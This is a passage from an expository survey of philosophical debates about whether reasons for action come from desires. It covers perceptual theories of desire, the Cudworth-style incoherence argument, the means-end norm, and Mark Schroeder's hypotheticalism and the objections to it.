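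Gregory offers two counterexamples to perceptual theories. The trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* made the film look thrilling, but he had heard it was terrible and didn't much want to see it. *The King's Speech* looked excruciatingly dull, but he had heard it was fantastic and made sacrifices to see it. His desires followed his beliefs rather than how things appeared. More generally, advice and deliberation often change what we want but don't normally change how things look. This is a good objection to comparing desire closely with eyesight. A defender could reply that a friend's recommendation can make a film seem more appealing, but Gregory thinks the appearances would then be hard to tell apart from beliefs.

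Perceptual theories might also explain how desires give us reasons. Seeing rain gives you a reason to believe that it is raining, so perhaps wanting to give to charity gives you a reason to give, by presenting giving as good. Archer argues in *Do Desires Provide Reasons?* that desires don't give reasons in this way, even if they present their objects as good.

Suppose you are in a room without windows and use a counting rhyme to choose between "rainy", "overcast" and "sunny". Even if the rhyme picks the right answer, it gives you no evidence, so believing the result would be irrational. Now suppose you are sitting under a tree and a small branch is about to fall within your reach. Catching it would neither help nor harm you. It wouldn't be irrational to decide to catch it because you wanted to or, if you had no desire either way, to flip a coin and follow the result. Archer concludes that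 a coin can take the place of a desire, but nothing of the kind can take the place of a perception.

Someone might object that following the coin makes sense only if you already want to do one of the two things, and that this desire gives you your reason. Archer replies that perceptions don't support beliefs in that way. If you can see through a thin curtain only that it is raining or snowing, a counting rhyme can't entitle you to believe that it is snowing.

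Archer may have found a difference between belief and action rather than between perception and desire. Believing something without any evidence is irrational, but doing something harmless for no reason isn't. So even though you could rationally catch the branch without wanting to, wanting to might still give you a reason. A better test would add a small harm, such as a scratched hand. The coin then clearly couldn't justify reaching for the branch, and philosophers would disagree about whether the desire could.

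### The hard cases

A baby can want its mother to pick it up long before it has the concept of a reason, and a cat can want milk. David Velleman raised this objection to theories on which desires represent things as good, and Copp and Sobel raise it against Scanlon. Scanlon allows that some urges involve no concepts, but he thinks a mere urge isn't what we ordinarily mean by a desire. It is hard to believe that the baby has only an urge and not a desire in the ordinary sense.

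Gregory thinks we can either credit animals with a very minimal grasp of reasons, much as we credit cats with a minimal grasp of what milk is, or say that they have only drives and no desires. He suggests that the first answer may suit chimpanzees and the second salmon. Both answers have drawbacks. If being drawn to milk is enough for a cat to count as believing that it has a reason to drink, then such a belief is hard to distinguish from mere attraction, which is close to what Copp and Sobel think desire is. If cats have only drives, then Gregory's theory doesn't cover everything we ordinarily call wanting.

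Archer suggests a narrower reply on behalf of these theories: they need only cover desires that can justify what a person does. No one asks a baby to justify what it does, so the theories don't have to cover a baby's desires. That answers Velleman if the aim is to explain how desires give reasons, but it doesn't help Scanlon, who was trying to say what a desire is.

An ex-smoker may crave a cigarette while being sure that there is no good reason to have one. Scanlon's account handles this fairly well, because smoking can still seem worthwhile to her even though she judges that it isn't. It has more difficulty with a woman who stops to smell a rose and says that she just felt like it. Scanlon concedes that people act on such whims, and even that a whim might itself provide a minor reason, but he calls these cases special and trivial. Copp and Sobel reply that even a trivial case refutes the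 claim that every desire moves us through an apparent reason.

The ex-smoker is a harder case for Gregory's theory. He discusses a similar one, a heroin addict called Amy who craves the drug strongly but believes she has very little reason to take it. He suggests that she has only a weak desire, which moves her far more than it should, or that a compulsion moves her instead, or that both move her, along with a desire to avoid withdrawal. Real addicts may well fit this last description. But if any strong craving can count as a compulsion when it is stronger than the person's beliefs about her reasons would predict, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

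Scanlon's desire for a new computer also looks like a counterexample to Gregory's view, since Scanlon judges that he has no reason to buy one. Gregory answers that Scanlon surely thinks he has some reason, because he would take one if it were free and no trouble to get. The desire may also be weaker than it feels. For example, Gregory wants to avoid torturing people much more than he wants bacon sandwiches, but he thinks about bacon sandwiches far more often.

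Sally knows that she has very good reasons to give up smoking, but she carries on. Gregory says that she does want to give up, which is why her situation is frustrating, but that she lacks motivation. He says desire has the power to motivate people but doesn't always do so, just as beer has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so. He says the same about people with depression, who may see reasons to do things and not be moved at all.

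Tabatha, who has bad teeth, knows she should go to the dentist but insists she doesn't want to. Gregory points out that she might still ring the surgery and say "I want to see the dentist today", so she probably means only that she doesn't want the pain. Scanlon can accept that she has no desire to go, because he thinks that judging she has a reason to go can be enough to get her there, even if she never sees going in a favourable light.

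### Attention as an effect of desire

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu accepts that desires direct our attention, but thinks Scanlon has mistaken this effect of desire for part of what desire is. In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) says that a desire necessarily motivates us when combined with a belief about how to get what we want. It also necessarily causes pleasure when satisfaction comes to seem more likely or when we imagine it vividly, and displeasure when satisfaction comes to seem less likely. Desires also turn our attention to things we associate with what we want, but he thinks they don't have to.

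Sinhababu would therefore say that Scanlon keeps noticing the advertisements because he wants a computer. In *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, Sinhababu (2016) likewise argues that moral reasons stand out to a virtuous person as food does to a hungry one, because in both cases a desire directs attention. His *Reply to Symposiasts* (2018) also uses desire to explain evaluative beliefs. The desires in our emotional dispositions cause pleasant or unpleasant feelings, which lead us to judge things good or bad, much as experiences of colour lead us to beliefs about colour.

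Some of Copp and Sobel's examples favour this view. In one, a man wants to go home at the end of the day without his attention turning insistently to the pleasures of home. In another, borrowed from Michael Smith, a vain man walks out of his way to buy his newspaper at a stand with a mirror. He wants to look at himself, but he would sincerely deny that this is why he goes there, or that he sees any reason to look. If directed attention is only a common effect of desire, it is no surprise that it is sometimes missing. Scanlon could reply that the vain man sees a reason without realising it, but he would need evidence for this other than the desire itself.

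### Evidence from the brain

Timothy Schroeder (not Mark Schroeder) uses neuroscience to argue against Scanlon. In his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), he traces the causes of bodily movement back through the brain and asks where a judgement about reasons could fit among them.

Suppose you walk into your office and see a new book on your desk. Seeing it and thinking about it happen in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and prepare several possible movements, such as saying "book" and reaching out. Deeper structures called the basal ganglia hold these movements back by default. They release one in response to signals from the cortex together with dopamine, a chemical that comes from the brain's reward system. That system compares the reward you get with the reward it has learned to predict. Dopamine rises if the reward is greater than predicted, falls if it is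 smaller and otherwise stays level.

On Scanlon's view, as Timothy Schroeder understands it, intentional action comes only from judgements about reasons. Such a judgement might occur in the cortex and move us without help from the reward system. But when a prepared movement breaks through the inhibition by itself, the result seems to be a tic like those in Tourette syndrome, which people experience as involuntary. Strong connections within the basal ganglia can also release a movement more or less regardless of the current reward signal, but that is how habits work.

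An experiment on learning illustrates the difference between habit and memory. Subjects guessed whether images predicted rain or shine, and found out after each guess whether they were right. People with amnesia improved almost as quickly as healthy people, although they couldn't consciously remember the trials. People with Parkinson's disease, which kills the cells that supply dopamine to the basal ganglia, remembered the trials normally but kept guessing almost at random. Timothy Schroeder concludes that the basal ganglia form habits with the help of dopamine. Since most deliberate actions are neither tics nor habits, he thinks they must depend on the reward system in some other way.

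Parkinson's disease is evidence against the idea that the reward signal is itself the judgement about reasons. People with severe Parkinson's find it very hard to start moving, but they don't change their minds about what they have reason to do. If the signal were the judgement, they would have stopped making the judgement, even if they said otherwise. Increased activity in the reward system also normally causes pleasure, while judging that one has a reason to do something normally does not.

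The judgement might instead consist of a thought in the cortex together with its connection to the reward system. Timothy Schroeder considers this the most promising reply, but he points out that plain sights and tastes have the same connection. The taste of mango can lead someone to reach for another slice, although a taste isn't a judgement about reasons. Scanlon would have to say either that the taste has this effect only through such a judgement, which no evidence supports, or that reaching for the mango isn't really an action.

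Timothy Schroeder thinks a different theory fits the brain better. He defends it in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and, with Nomy Arpaly, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this theory, to desire something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that is connected to the reward system, so that it counts as a reward. The same connection explains why desires move us to act and why getting what we want pleases us. People can desire tastes and colours in this way, and more abstract things such as not telling lies.

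He hopes only that the argument is moderately compelling. It makes it unlikely that judgements about reasons are the only things that move us, because the dopamine signal helps determine which movement occurs. The argument is weaker against a more modest version of Scanlon's view. Scanlon already accepts that a judgement moves people only if they have the dispositions that make them rational, and the reward system may be part of what gives them those dispositions. Parkinson's disease shows that we need dopamine to act, but this doesn't show that the dopamine signal is a motive, since we also need the motor cortex to act and no one thinks that is a motive.

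Gregory's theory is harder to test in this way because he separates desire from motivation. He can say that a woman paralysed by Parkinson's disease still believes she has a reason to stand up, and so still wants to, but that her desire no longer moves her. Timothy Schroeder would presumably agree that she wants to stand up. Deciding between the two theories would require a person who believes she has a reason to do something but whose reward system doesn't treat it as a reward, and a way to tell, without relying on either theory, whether she wants to do it.

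## Is it incoherent to say that every reason comes from a desire?

The objections so far have depended on what a desire is. Another objection would apply whatever desires turned out to be, because it concerns how a desire could explain a reason. Some philosophers think it shows that the desire-based theory contradicts itself.

Suppose Joe wants coffee and the café on the corner sells it, so he has a reason to go there. The argument then runs:

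1. Joe's desire gives him this reason only because he has a more general reason, to do what satisfies his desires.
2. According to the desire-based theory, some desire must explain that general reason too.
3. But by step 1, a desire gives Joe a reason only if he already has the general reason.
4. So any attempt to explain the general reason by a desire presupposes the very reason it was meant to explain.
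5. If no desire explains the general reason, Joe has a reason that doesn't come from a desire, and the theory is false.

A further desire doesn't help. Joe might want his desires to be satisfied, but by step 1 this desire gives him a reason only if he already has a reason to satisfy his desires.

Mark Schroeder calls the two outcomes incoherence and chauvinism. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the theory looks incoherent if our reason to serve our desires itself depends on a desire, and chauvinistic if this is the only reason that doesn't. Anyone who makes this one exception has to explain why there are no others. Someone who accepts that everybody has a reason to satisfy their desires, whatever those are, can hardly object to a universal reason to help Katie just because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

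### Cudworth and God's commands

The argument is much older than the modern debate about desires. Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, traces it to Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century English philosopher who used it against the view that all our obligations come from God's commands. If your neighbour tells you to bring him his slippers, you aren't obliged to do it, so God's commands must have an authority that your neighbour's lack. The natural explanation is that you ought to do what God commands. But God couldn't create that obligation by commanding everyone to obey him, because the command would bind only people who were already obliged to obey him.

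Schroeder points out that the same reasoning would rule out any theory that explains everything we ought to do in a single way, whether by self-interest, a hypothetical contract or what would do the most good. He thinks it would be very surprising if so short an argument could show so much, and he finds an ambiguity in it. "You ought to do what God commands" can mean that if God commands you to do something, you ought to do it. It can also mean that you already ought to obey God. The first claim could be true even if God had never commanded anything and nobody had any obligations.

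The argument about Joe contains the same ambiguity. "Joe has a reason to do what satisfies his desires" might mean only that if an action would get Joe something he wants, he has a reason to do it. This claim could be true of a man who wanted nothing and had no reason to do anything. Since it doesn't imply that anybody has a reason, a theory about where people's reasons come from doesn't have to trace the claim to a desire. The argument works only if satisfying his desires is itself something Joe has a reason to do, whatever he happens to want.

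### The standard model

Schroeder has found that philosophers who like Cudworth's argument are not at all put off when someone points out the ambiguity. He thinks this is because a conditional claim of this kind seems to need an explanation. Most ways a person can be related to an action have no bearing on whether she ought to do it. For example, she might be 30 miles south of a piece of paper on which someone has written the action down in Sanskrit. If wanting something does have a bearing, we should be able to say why.

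Schroeder uses the case of Rachel, whose poetry professor has told her to spend an hour every morning writing about whatever she is thinking about. On Thursday she is thinking about Phil's smile, so she ought to write about it. Her thinking about it explains why she ought to write about it only because she ought to do her assignment anyway, and on Thursday that means writing about Phil's smile.

Schroeder calls this pattern the standard model. An explanation follows it if a fact obliges someone to do one thing by making it a way of doing something else that she ought to do independently of that fact. The model also applies to reasons, as when Schroeder explains that Al has a reason to go to the diner because going there is a way of keeping his promises. Step 1 explains Joe's reason in the same way. According to this step, his wanting coffee makes going to the café a way of satisfying his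 desires, which he already has reason to do.

Everyone can accept that many explanations follow this model, but the incoherence argument depends on the much stronger claim that they all do, which Schroeder calls the standard model theory. On that theory, any explanation of why two people ought to do different things must cite something they both ought to do, so Ronnie and Bradley would have to share a reason after all.

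The standard model theory would make a common worry about morality incoherent. Many people find it easier to see why John, who likes skiing, ought to ski than why everyone, whatever they are like, ought to give money to relieve hunger. If the theory is true, we can explain why John ought to ski only if there is also something that everyone ought to do, so it would be incoherent to explain his case while doubting that there are any universal requirements. This shows that the theory is a controversial claim about ethics rather than an obvious truth about explanation, though it doesn't refute the theory.

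### Saying what it is to have a reason

Some explanations outside ethics resemble the standard model. For example, you can drive from Philadelphia to Anchorage because you can drive from Philadelphia to Destruction Bay, in the Yukon. This explanation is incomplete unless you can also drive from Destruction Bay to Anchorage, so it relies on a further fact about where you can drive.

Schroeder contrasts this with the case of Marcus, who is north of Chicago because he is in Milwaukee. To complete the explanation, we need only add that Milwaukee is north of Chicago, and that for a person to be north of a place just is for him to be somewhere north of it. We don't need to find another place that Marcus is north of. At the South Pole, he wouldn't be north of anywhere, but it would still be true that he would be north of Chicago if he went to Milwaukee.

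Schroeder calls this kind of explanation constitutive, because it depends on what being north of a place consists in. A defender of the desire-based theory can explain Joe's reason in the same way. Suppose that having a reason to do something just is being able to bring about something one wants by doing it. Joe wants coffee and can get it by going to the café, so he has a reason to go. He needs no earlier reason to satisfy his desires, just as Marcus needn't already be north of somewhere. If so, step 1 of the argument is false. Hypotheticalism is a theory of this kind, though Schroeder's account of reasons differs from this simple one.

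Joe may still have a general reason to satisfy his desires, perhaps because he wants to be happy and satisfying more of them would make him happier. The theory can allow this, as long as his other reasons don't depend on it.

Many philosophers reject the constitutive explanation, on which having a reason consists in facts about what one desires. They may be right, but they need an argument other than the charge of incoherence to show it. Cudworth and his eighteenth-century follower Richard Price saw this. Price argued that if "right" simply meant "commanded by God", it would be absurd to ask whether it is right to obey God's commands, because we would only be asking whether obeying a command is obeying a command. Schroeder thinks such arguments don't settle the matter, since a theory can say what rightness is without claiming to say what the word means. Whether or not he is right, the charge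 of incoherence adds nothing to the case against such theories, because it works only against someone who has already given up the constitutive explanation.

This also explains why many people find Cudworth's argument convincing against the theory that God's commands explain what we ought to do, but much less convincing against the theory that the amount of good our actions produce explains it, although the reasoning is the same. Schroeder suggests that they find it more plausible that being what we ought to do is the same thing as producing the most good than that it is the same thing as being commanded by God.

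### Wanting the end and taking the means

A related objection starts from the rational requirement to take the means to our ends, which many defenders of the desire-based theory accept. These defenders tend to be instrumentalists, who hold that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot (Fehige 2001, *Instrumentalism*). Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, observes that most philosophers consider this requirement uncontroversial but have said little about why we are subject to it. She argues that we cannot be unless we are also required to have certain ends.

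*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin 2001) sets out part of Korsgaard's case against the desire-based theory. A requirement can guide people only if they could fail to meet it. If people's ends are simply whatever they pursue, they can't fail to pursue their ends. The theory must therefore distinguish what people really want from what they pursue. But then, Korsgaard argues, it needs a principle that people ought to pursue what they really want, and this principle goes beyond the requirement to take means to ends.

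Hubin can easily make the distinction. Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and keeps the peace in the hope of getting one, but only standing up to her mother would work, so Amelia's own ends count against what she is doing. Hubin replies that the principle that people ought to pursue what they really want just restates the desire-based theory.

James Dreier's *Humean Doubts about Categorical Imperatives* (2001) gives a different reason to think that the means-end norm can't come from a desire. Suppose a woman wants to catch an early train and knows that she must set her alarm, but isn't at all moved to set it. Giving her a second desire, to take the means to her ends, wouldn't help, because setting the alarm is only a means to satisfying that desire too, and means don't move her. A third desire would fail for the same reason. Lewis Carroll told a similar story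 about logic, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Each time Achilles adds a premise that the conclusion follows, the tortoise accepts it but still won't draw the conclusion.

Dreier concludes that the means-end norm applies to people whether or not they want to follow it. He doesn't think this helps the case for moral requirements, because the means-end norm has a special status in that someone who didn't follow it couldn't have any reasons. Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, reports that other philosophers go further and hold that anyone who accepts one command of pure reason has no principled ground for doubting that there could be others, such as the commands of morality.

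Finlay thinks they look in the wrong place for the authority of the norm that we should take the means to our ends. They ask which desire gives the norm its authority, and since no single desire is always present, they conclude that reason must give it. His answer is "whichever desire would have us seek the end". The woman's desire to catch the train already counts in favour of setting the alarm, because she will miss the train if she doesn't set it. Every desire counts in favour of the means to its end in the same way, but this is just a feature that desires share, and it doesn't require a further norm.

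This seems the right reply to the regress. Dreier's example shows that a second desire can't move the woman to set the alarm if the first has failed to. But the first desire may still have given her a reason to set it, since people can fail to be moved by reasons they have.

Finlay also claims, more radically, that there is no means-end norm, because nobody could violate it. He argues that to intend an end is to intend to do whatever is necessary to bring it about. On his view, a smoker who lights a cigarette after resolving never to smoke again has abandoned that resolution, at least for the moment, or has persuaded himself that this one doesn't count. This claim is much less convincing. Finlay can redescribe any apparent counterexample in one of these ways, but people do seem to put off what they know they must do today without having given up their plans. His reply to the regress doesn't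 depend on this claim.

There is another reason the means-end norm may not threaten the desire-based theory. Finlay imagines a man who intends to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, then realises that he could get one only by stealing it. He surely isn't rationally required to steal. At most, he is required either to steal the ring or to give up the plan. The norm therefore forbids a combination of attitudes, and it applies even if he is wrong to believe that he would have to steal. Since the desire-based theory is about objective reasons, a requirement to be consistent would be a counterexample only if everyone always had an objective reason to be consistent, which philosophers dispute. Finlay notes that Scanlon and Joseph Raz, for instance, accept that it is irrational not to take what one knows to be the necessary means, but deny that principles of rationality prescribe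 what to do.

### Can ends give reasons if there is no reason for the ends?

Korsgaard's objection has another part, which the replies about means and ends don't touch. Taking the means to an end seems worthwhile only if the end is worth pursuing. *Hypothetical Imperatives* (2010), a short piece on hypothetical imperatives, compares a theory that tells us only to take the means to our ends to an irrigation system without any water. According to Hubin, the same worry lies behind both Korsgaard's argument and Quinn's example of Radio Man. He presents it as a conflict among three claims:

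- Practical reason endorses something only if it serves one of the agent's ends.
- Ends cannot pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
- There are no reasons for or against our ultimate ends in themselves.

Together, these claims imply that practical reason never endorses anything. Hubin rejects the claim that ends must have reasons behind them, and he defends his position with an example from law. A by-law may be valid because a statute authorises it, and the statute because a constitution does, but the series has to end with some basic rule. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought we have to presuppose that the basic rule is valid. H. L. A. Hart replied that it is neither valid nor invalid. It is the basic rule because people accept it, and the validity of any other rule consists in meeting the conditions that the basic rule sets. Asking whether the basic rule is valid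 is like asking whether the metal bar in Paris that served as the standard metre was itself correct.

Hubin thinks our ultimate ends play a similar role. On his view, for an action to be rationally advisable is just for it to be suitably related to what the agent values, so the values themselves don't have to be advisable. This is another constitutive explanation, and it makes the theory coherent. But Hubin admits that it makes reasons less impressive. A committed Nazi may have reasons to act on Nazi values, though Hubin would urge him to act against them. An objectivist can fairly answer that Hubin has explained only what counts in favour of an action from the Nazi's point of view, when the dispute was about what really counts in favour of it. That is a strong objection to Hubin's account of what a reason is, but it doesn't show that his theory contradicts itself.

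### Reasons that come from values

Some objectivists hope to avoid the problem by saying that reasons come from what is valuable. Jonathan Dancy suggested that such explanations might be an alternative to both the standard model and Schroeder's constitutive approach. Schroeder (2010), in *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy*, answers that these explanations face the same choice.

Suppose the value of your friend's health explains your reason to drive her to hospital. This may be because you have a more general reason to promote what is valuable. If the value of promoting valuable things explains that general reason, the explanation is circular. If nothing of value explains it, at least one reason doesn't come from values. Alternatively, a reason may just be something that helps explain why an action would promote something valuable. That is a constitutive explanation, even though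 it leaves the notion of value unexplained. Schroeder allows that there may be a third way for values to explain reasons, but he thinks desires could then explain them in a matching way.

Schroeder makes this point against the standard model theory, which he calls "one of the most powerful false ideas in all of moral philosophy". He rejects value-based theories on other grounds. The point is good, but it doesn't apply to every objectivist. Primitivists about reasons, who think that being a reason can't be explained in other terms, can say that the fact that Katie needs help is simply a reason to help her. Their view can't be circular in this way because it offers no general explanation of reasons.

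### What the argument defeats

The argument refutes anyone who holds both that every reason comes from a desire and that desires give us reasons because we have a general reason to satisfy them. People can easily adopt this position without noticing, because "we have reason to do what satisfies our desires" sounds like a summary of the desire-based theory.

A philosopher could keep the general reason and admit that no desire explains it. This view is coherent, and Dreier's claim that nobody could have reasons without the means-end norm suggests one way to argue that the exception isn't arbitrary. But its defenders can no longer say that all reasons come from desires, and they can't dismiss moral reasons merely because those reasons are supposed to apply to everyone.

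Someone else might accept only the conditional claim that if an action would get you something you want, you have a reason to do it, and say that nothing explains why it is true. This view is also consistent, and it allows every reason to come from a desire. But it treats that claim as a basic normative truth that holds whatever anyone wants, so it has little advantage over objectivism for people who find such truths mysterious.

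Constitutive versions of the theory avoid the argument, but they need an account of what a reason is. Schroeder accepts this task and, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his essay collection *Explaining the Reasons We Share*, holds that such an account is complete only if it analyses the basic normative notions in non-normative terms.

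## How can reasons be reduced to desires, and what does the reduction cost?

Mark Schroeder's hypotheticalism tries to say in wholly non-normative terms what it is to be a reason, and not just when people have reasons. According to the definition in his book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), a fact R is a reason for a person X to do an action A when X has a desire whose object is some outcome p, and R helps explain why X's doing A promotes p. An action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than it would be if the person did nothing.

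Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Ronnie has a 5 per cent chance of dancing tonight if he does nothing and an 80 per cent chance if he goes to the party. Going promotes his dancing because it raises that chance by 75 percentage points. The fact that there will be dancing at the party helps explain the rise, since at a party without dancing his chance would still be about 5 per cent. Because Ronnie wants to dance, the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for him to go. Going might raise Bradley's chance of dancing just as much, but he doesn't want to dance, so the rise gives him no reason to go.

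Two people exactly alike in their psychology and circumstances couldn't have different reasons. Schroeder thinks an impossibility like this needs explaining, which gives him a general motive for seeking a reduction. If having a reason just is having a desire that some action would promote, then people who share the desire and the circumstances must share the reason. He calls this argument suggestive rather than conclusive. It also doesn't favour desires in particular, because reducing reasons to some other non-normative fact could explain the pattern equally well.

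### Why the desire is not part of the reason

Many philosophers would say that Ronnie's full reason is that there will be dancing and he likes to dance. They assume that whatever helps explain why someone has a reason must be part of the reason. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, replies that a thing can depend on conditions that aren't parts of it. Someone has to meet certain conditions to be president of the United States, such as having won an election, but the election isn't part of the president. Ronnie's liking for dancing is likewise a background condition that has to be met for the dancing to be a reason.

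Schroeder's theory answers a common complaint about desire-based theories, that they make good deliberation seem self-absorbed. Someone who deliberates well thinks about her reasons, so if her desires are reasons, or parts of reasons, she has to think about her own desires. But a man deciding whether to help Katie should be thinking about Katie. Schroeder can agree, because on his theory the man's reason is that she needs help, and he can act on it without considering what he wants.

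Gregory (2011), in *Slaves of the Passions?*, still objects that a person who is deliberating may consider anything that bears on her reasons, and on Schroeder's theory her desires always do. The man may therefore ask whether helping would serve anything he wants, and let the answer decide whether Katie's need counts at all. Gregory thinks that giving facts about oneself this special status is a kind of narcissism. The objection is serious if moral reasons depend on particular desires that the man might lack. It matters less if almost any desire would give him the reason, as Schroeder hopes to show, because then he couldn't excuse himself by examining his desires.

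Bedke (2008), in *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?*, noticed that treating desires as background conditions also causes a difficulty about Ronnie himself. Ronnie had reasons to put on his shoes, leave the house and find the dance floor. Once he is there, he should have a reason to dance, but that reason would have to be a fact that explains why his dancing promotes his dancing. Dancing might serve some further desire of his, but nothing guarantees that he has one. The only other candidate Bedke can find is the fact that by dancing Ronnie makes it the case that he dances. Nobody would give that as a reason, and thinking about it would be a stranger way to deliberate than thinking about one's desires.

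Bedke thinks the problem is general. He asks whether your only reason to rescue your wife from a lake could be that doing so makes it the case that you rescue her. Schroeder has a fairly good reply. You presumably want your wife to live, and the fact that she can't swim helps explain why pulling her out would promote that. In the same way, if Ronnie wants to enjoy himself, the fact that the band is good may be his reason to dance. But this reply works only if people never want an activity for its own sake. It also brings the theory closer to Derek Parfit's view that the enjoyment is what gives Ronnie his reason.

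### Too few reasons

Liz doesn't care about morality, other people's pain or whether anyone approves of her. Most people would say she still has a reason not to torture children. Schroeder thinks cases like hers refute many desire-based theories, but not his.

Schroeder's answer begins with Susan, who wants a cup of coffee and also wants to talk to other philosophers about an idea. The lounge has coffee, which also draws other philosophers, so the coffee is a reason for her to go there, and it would still be one if she lost either one of the two desires. He suggests that moral reasons work the same way, except that virtually any desire could explain them. If so, everyone would have them, and no one could escape them by ceasing to want some particular thing. This requires that desires explain reasons without being parts of them, because otherwise people with different desires could never have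 the same reason.

It is hard to see how any desire at all could explain a reason to help Katie, unless very weak connections count as promotion. Schroeder argues that they do. Suppose you want to be home by six and can take one of three roads. Timely will get you home by six but is ugly. Compromise is pretty and gives you a 50 per cent chance of being on time. Scenic is just as pretty as Compromise but will certainly make you late. You have some reason to take Compromise because it gives you a better chance than Scenic, and it still would if that chance were only 1 per cent. An action can therefore promote what you want even if it isn't necessary for getting it and will probably fail.

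Schroeder's fullest illustration concerns belief, and Evers (2009) discusses it at length in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*. Mary wants new shoes. An error about any subject might lead her into other errors, and one of these might stop her getting the shoes. So she has a reason to believe only what is true, whatever the subject. Gregory sketches a possible moral version. He wants to get to work in comfort, and a friend with a car might give him a lift. Murderers find it hard to make friends, so he has a reason not to murder anyone.

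An objectivist will say this is the wrong explanation even if everyone turns out to have the reason. Evers thinks Kant, for example, may well have meant that moral reasons don't depend on the content of our desires at all, which goes further than saying they don't depend on any one desire. This objection is strong because most people who believe murder is wrong would deny that the reason against it has anything to do with lifts to work.

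### Too many reasons

Loosening the definition of promotion worsens the opposite objection, that Hypotheticalism implies too many reasons. Schroeder's imaginary cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer, and staking out victims would help. His imaginary Aunt Margaret wants to recreate a photograph from a *Martha Stewart Living* catalogue on Mars, and since no one will give her a spacecraft, she would have to build one in her backyard. Hypotheticalism implies that Lucille has a reason to stake out victims and that Margaret has a reason to start building, but most people would say that neither does.

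Schroeder accepts that both women have reasons, but he thinks the reasons are very weak and that people are bad at telling a very weak reason from none. His example is the claim that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds false at first. It sounds slightly less absurd when he explains that your car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron. He then adds that this is about as poor as a reason can be, and that you would be irrational even to consider acting on it. The claim now sounds more reasonable, although its content hasn't changed.

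He explains the effect by how people use such sentences. We usually mention reasons to help someone decide what to do, so saying that there is a reason suggests that it is worth considering. The suggestion is stronger when the speaker doesn't say what the reason is, because almost every action has some weak reason in its favour and there would be little point in announcing that one exists.

The experiment is good evidence that we shouldn't put much trust in the judgement that someone has no reason at all, but it doesn't show that Lucille has one. It also doesn't address a separate problem Gregory found, which is that Schroeder's definition counts too many facts as reasons. The insides of cars stay dry in the rain, and this helps explain why making friends would raise Gregory's chance of a comfortable journey. So does the fact that the government maintains the road to his office. By Schroeder's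 definition, each of these facts is a reason for Gregory to make friends. Yet they seem like the wrong sort of fact to have any weight, whereas the iron in a car might be a weak reason to eat it. Gregory allows that a narrower definition might exclude them, but Schroeder needs the broad one to explain how everyone could have moral reasons.

### What makes a reason weighty

Schroeder's replies depend on the claim that Lucille's reason is weak and everyone's reason not to murder is strong. Most desire-based theorists would find this hard to explain, because they accept what he calls proportionalism, the view that a reason is weightier when the desire behind it is stronger and the action promotes that desire better.

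A simple version calculates the weight of a reason by multiplying the strength of the desire by how much the action raises the probability of satisfying it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that Lucille's desire to be an axe-murderer has a strength of 10 and that staking out victims raises her chance of success by 0.6. Her reason to stake them out then has a weight of 6. Lucille might also have a desire with a strength of 5 that helping Katie would make 0.001 more likely to be satisfied, which gives her a reason to help with a weight of 0.005. On these figures, Lucille has far more reason to stake out victims than to help Katie, so that is what she ought to do.

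Schroeder therefore rejects proportionalism. He thinks philosophers accept it mainly because they can't see what else the weight of a reason could consist in. He starts from the idea that a weighty reason is one that a person ought to give weight to when she deliberates. Since he explains what people ought to do in terms of reasons, he can explain a reason's weight in terms of further reasons.

An example about belief shows how this works. You see Tom Grabit come out of the library, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle, which is a good reason to believe that he stole it. Then you learn that Tom has an identical twin, Tim. This is a reason to put less weight on what you saw, though it isn't evidence that Tom is innocent. If the twins' mother says that Tim is in Bangkok, you have a reason to worry less about the twin, unless she is a notorious liar. The strength of your original reason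 depends on the strength of these further reasons.

Schroeder turned the idea into two rules, which Evers quotes. In outline:

1. One set of reasons outweighs another if it has something in it and the other set is empty.
2. It also outweighs the other set if the reasons for giving it more weight themselves outweigh the reasons for giving more weight to the other.

Only reasons of the right kind count in the second rule. Ryan can't stand Katie, so he has plenty of reasons to ignore her need, but Schroeder thinks they are of the wrong kind. He draws a comparison with chess, where the reasons that make a move correct or incorrect are those that people have just because they are playing chess. Weighing reasons is part of deciding what to do, which every agent does, so the right kind of reasons for weighing are those that every agent shares. The reasons that come from Ryan's dislike of Katie are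 not among them.

Suppose Katie's need is Ryan's only reason to help her, and his only reason not to is that he would miss a film. There is a reason on each side, so the first rule doesn't apply, and we have to look for shared reasons to give more weight to one side. If there is a shared reason to give more weight to Katie's need and none to give more weight to the film, he ought to help. If there are shared reasons on both sides, we have to weigh those by looking for further shared reasons. The rules give an answer only if one side eventually runs out of reasons.

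This is an ingenious way to make weight independent of how much anyone wants anything, but it seems to exclude too much. Evers imagines choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream when he likes both. He had chocolate yesterday and likes variety, which is an excellent reason to give more weight to his liking for vanilla, but not every agent shares that reason. Schroeder wrote in 2010 that he had treated deliberation in general as the relevant activity largely for convenience, and that another activity could take its place. But that assumption excluded Ryan's dislike of Katie, so a replacement would have to exclude it too, while still allowing Evers's taste for variety.

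Others prefer to keep the link with desire. *Why I'm still a proportionalist* (2016) argues that desire-based theorists should be proportionalists. Anyone who takes this approach needs a different answer to Lucille.

### Reasons for everything

McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, argues that Schroeder makes it so easy for an action to promote a desire that everyone has a reason to do everything. He calls this result "explosion".

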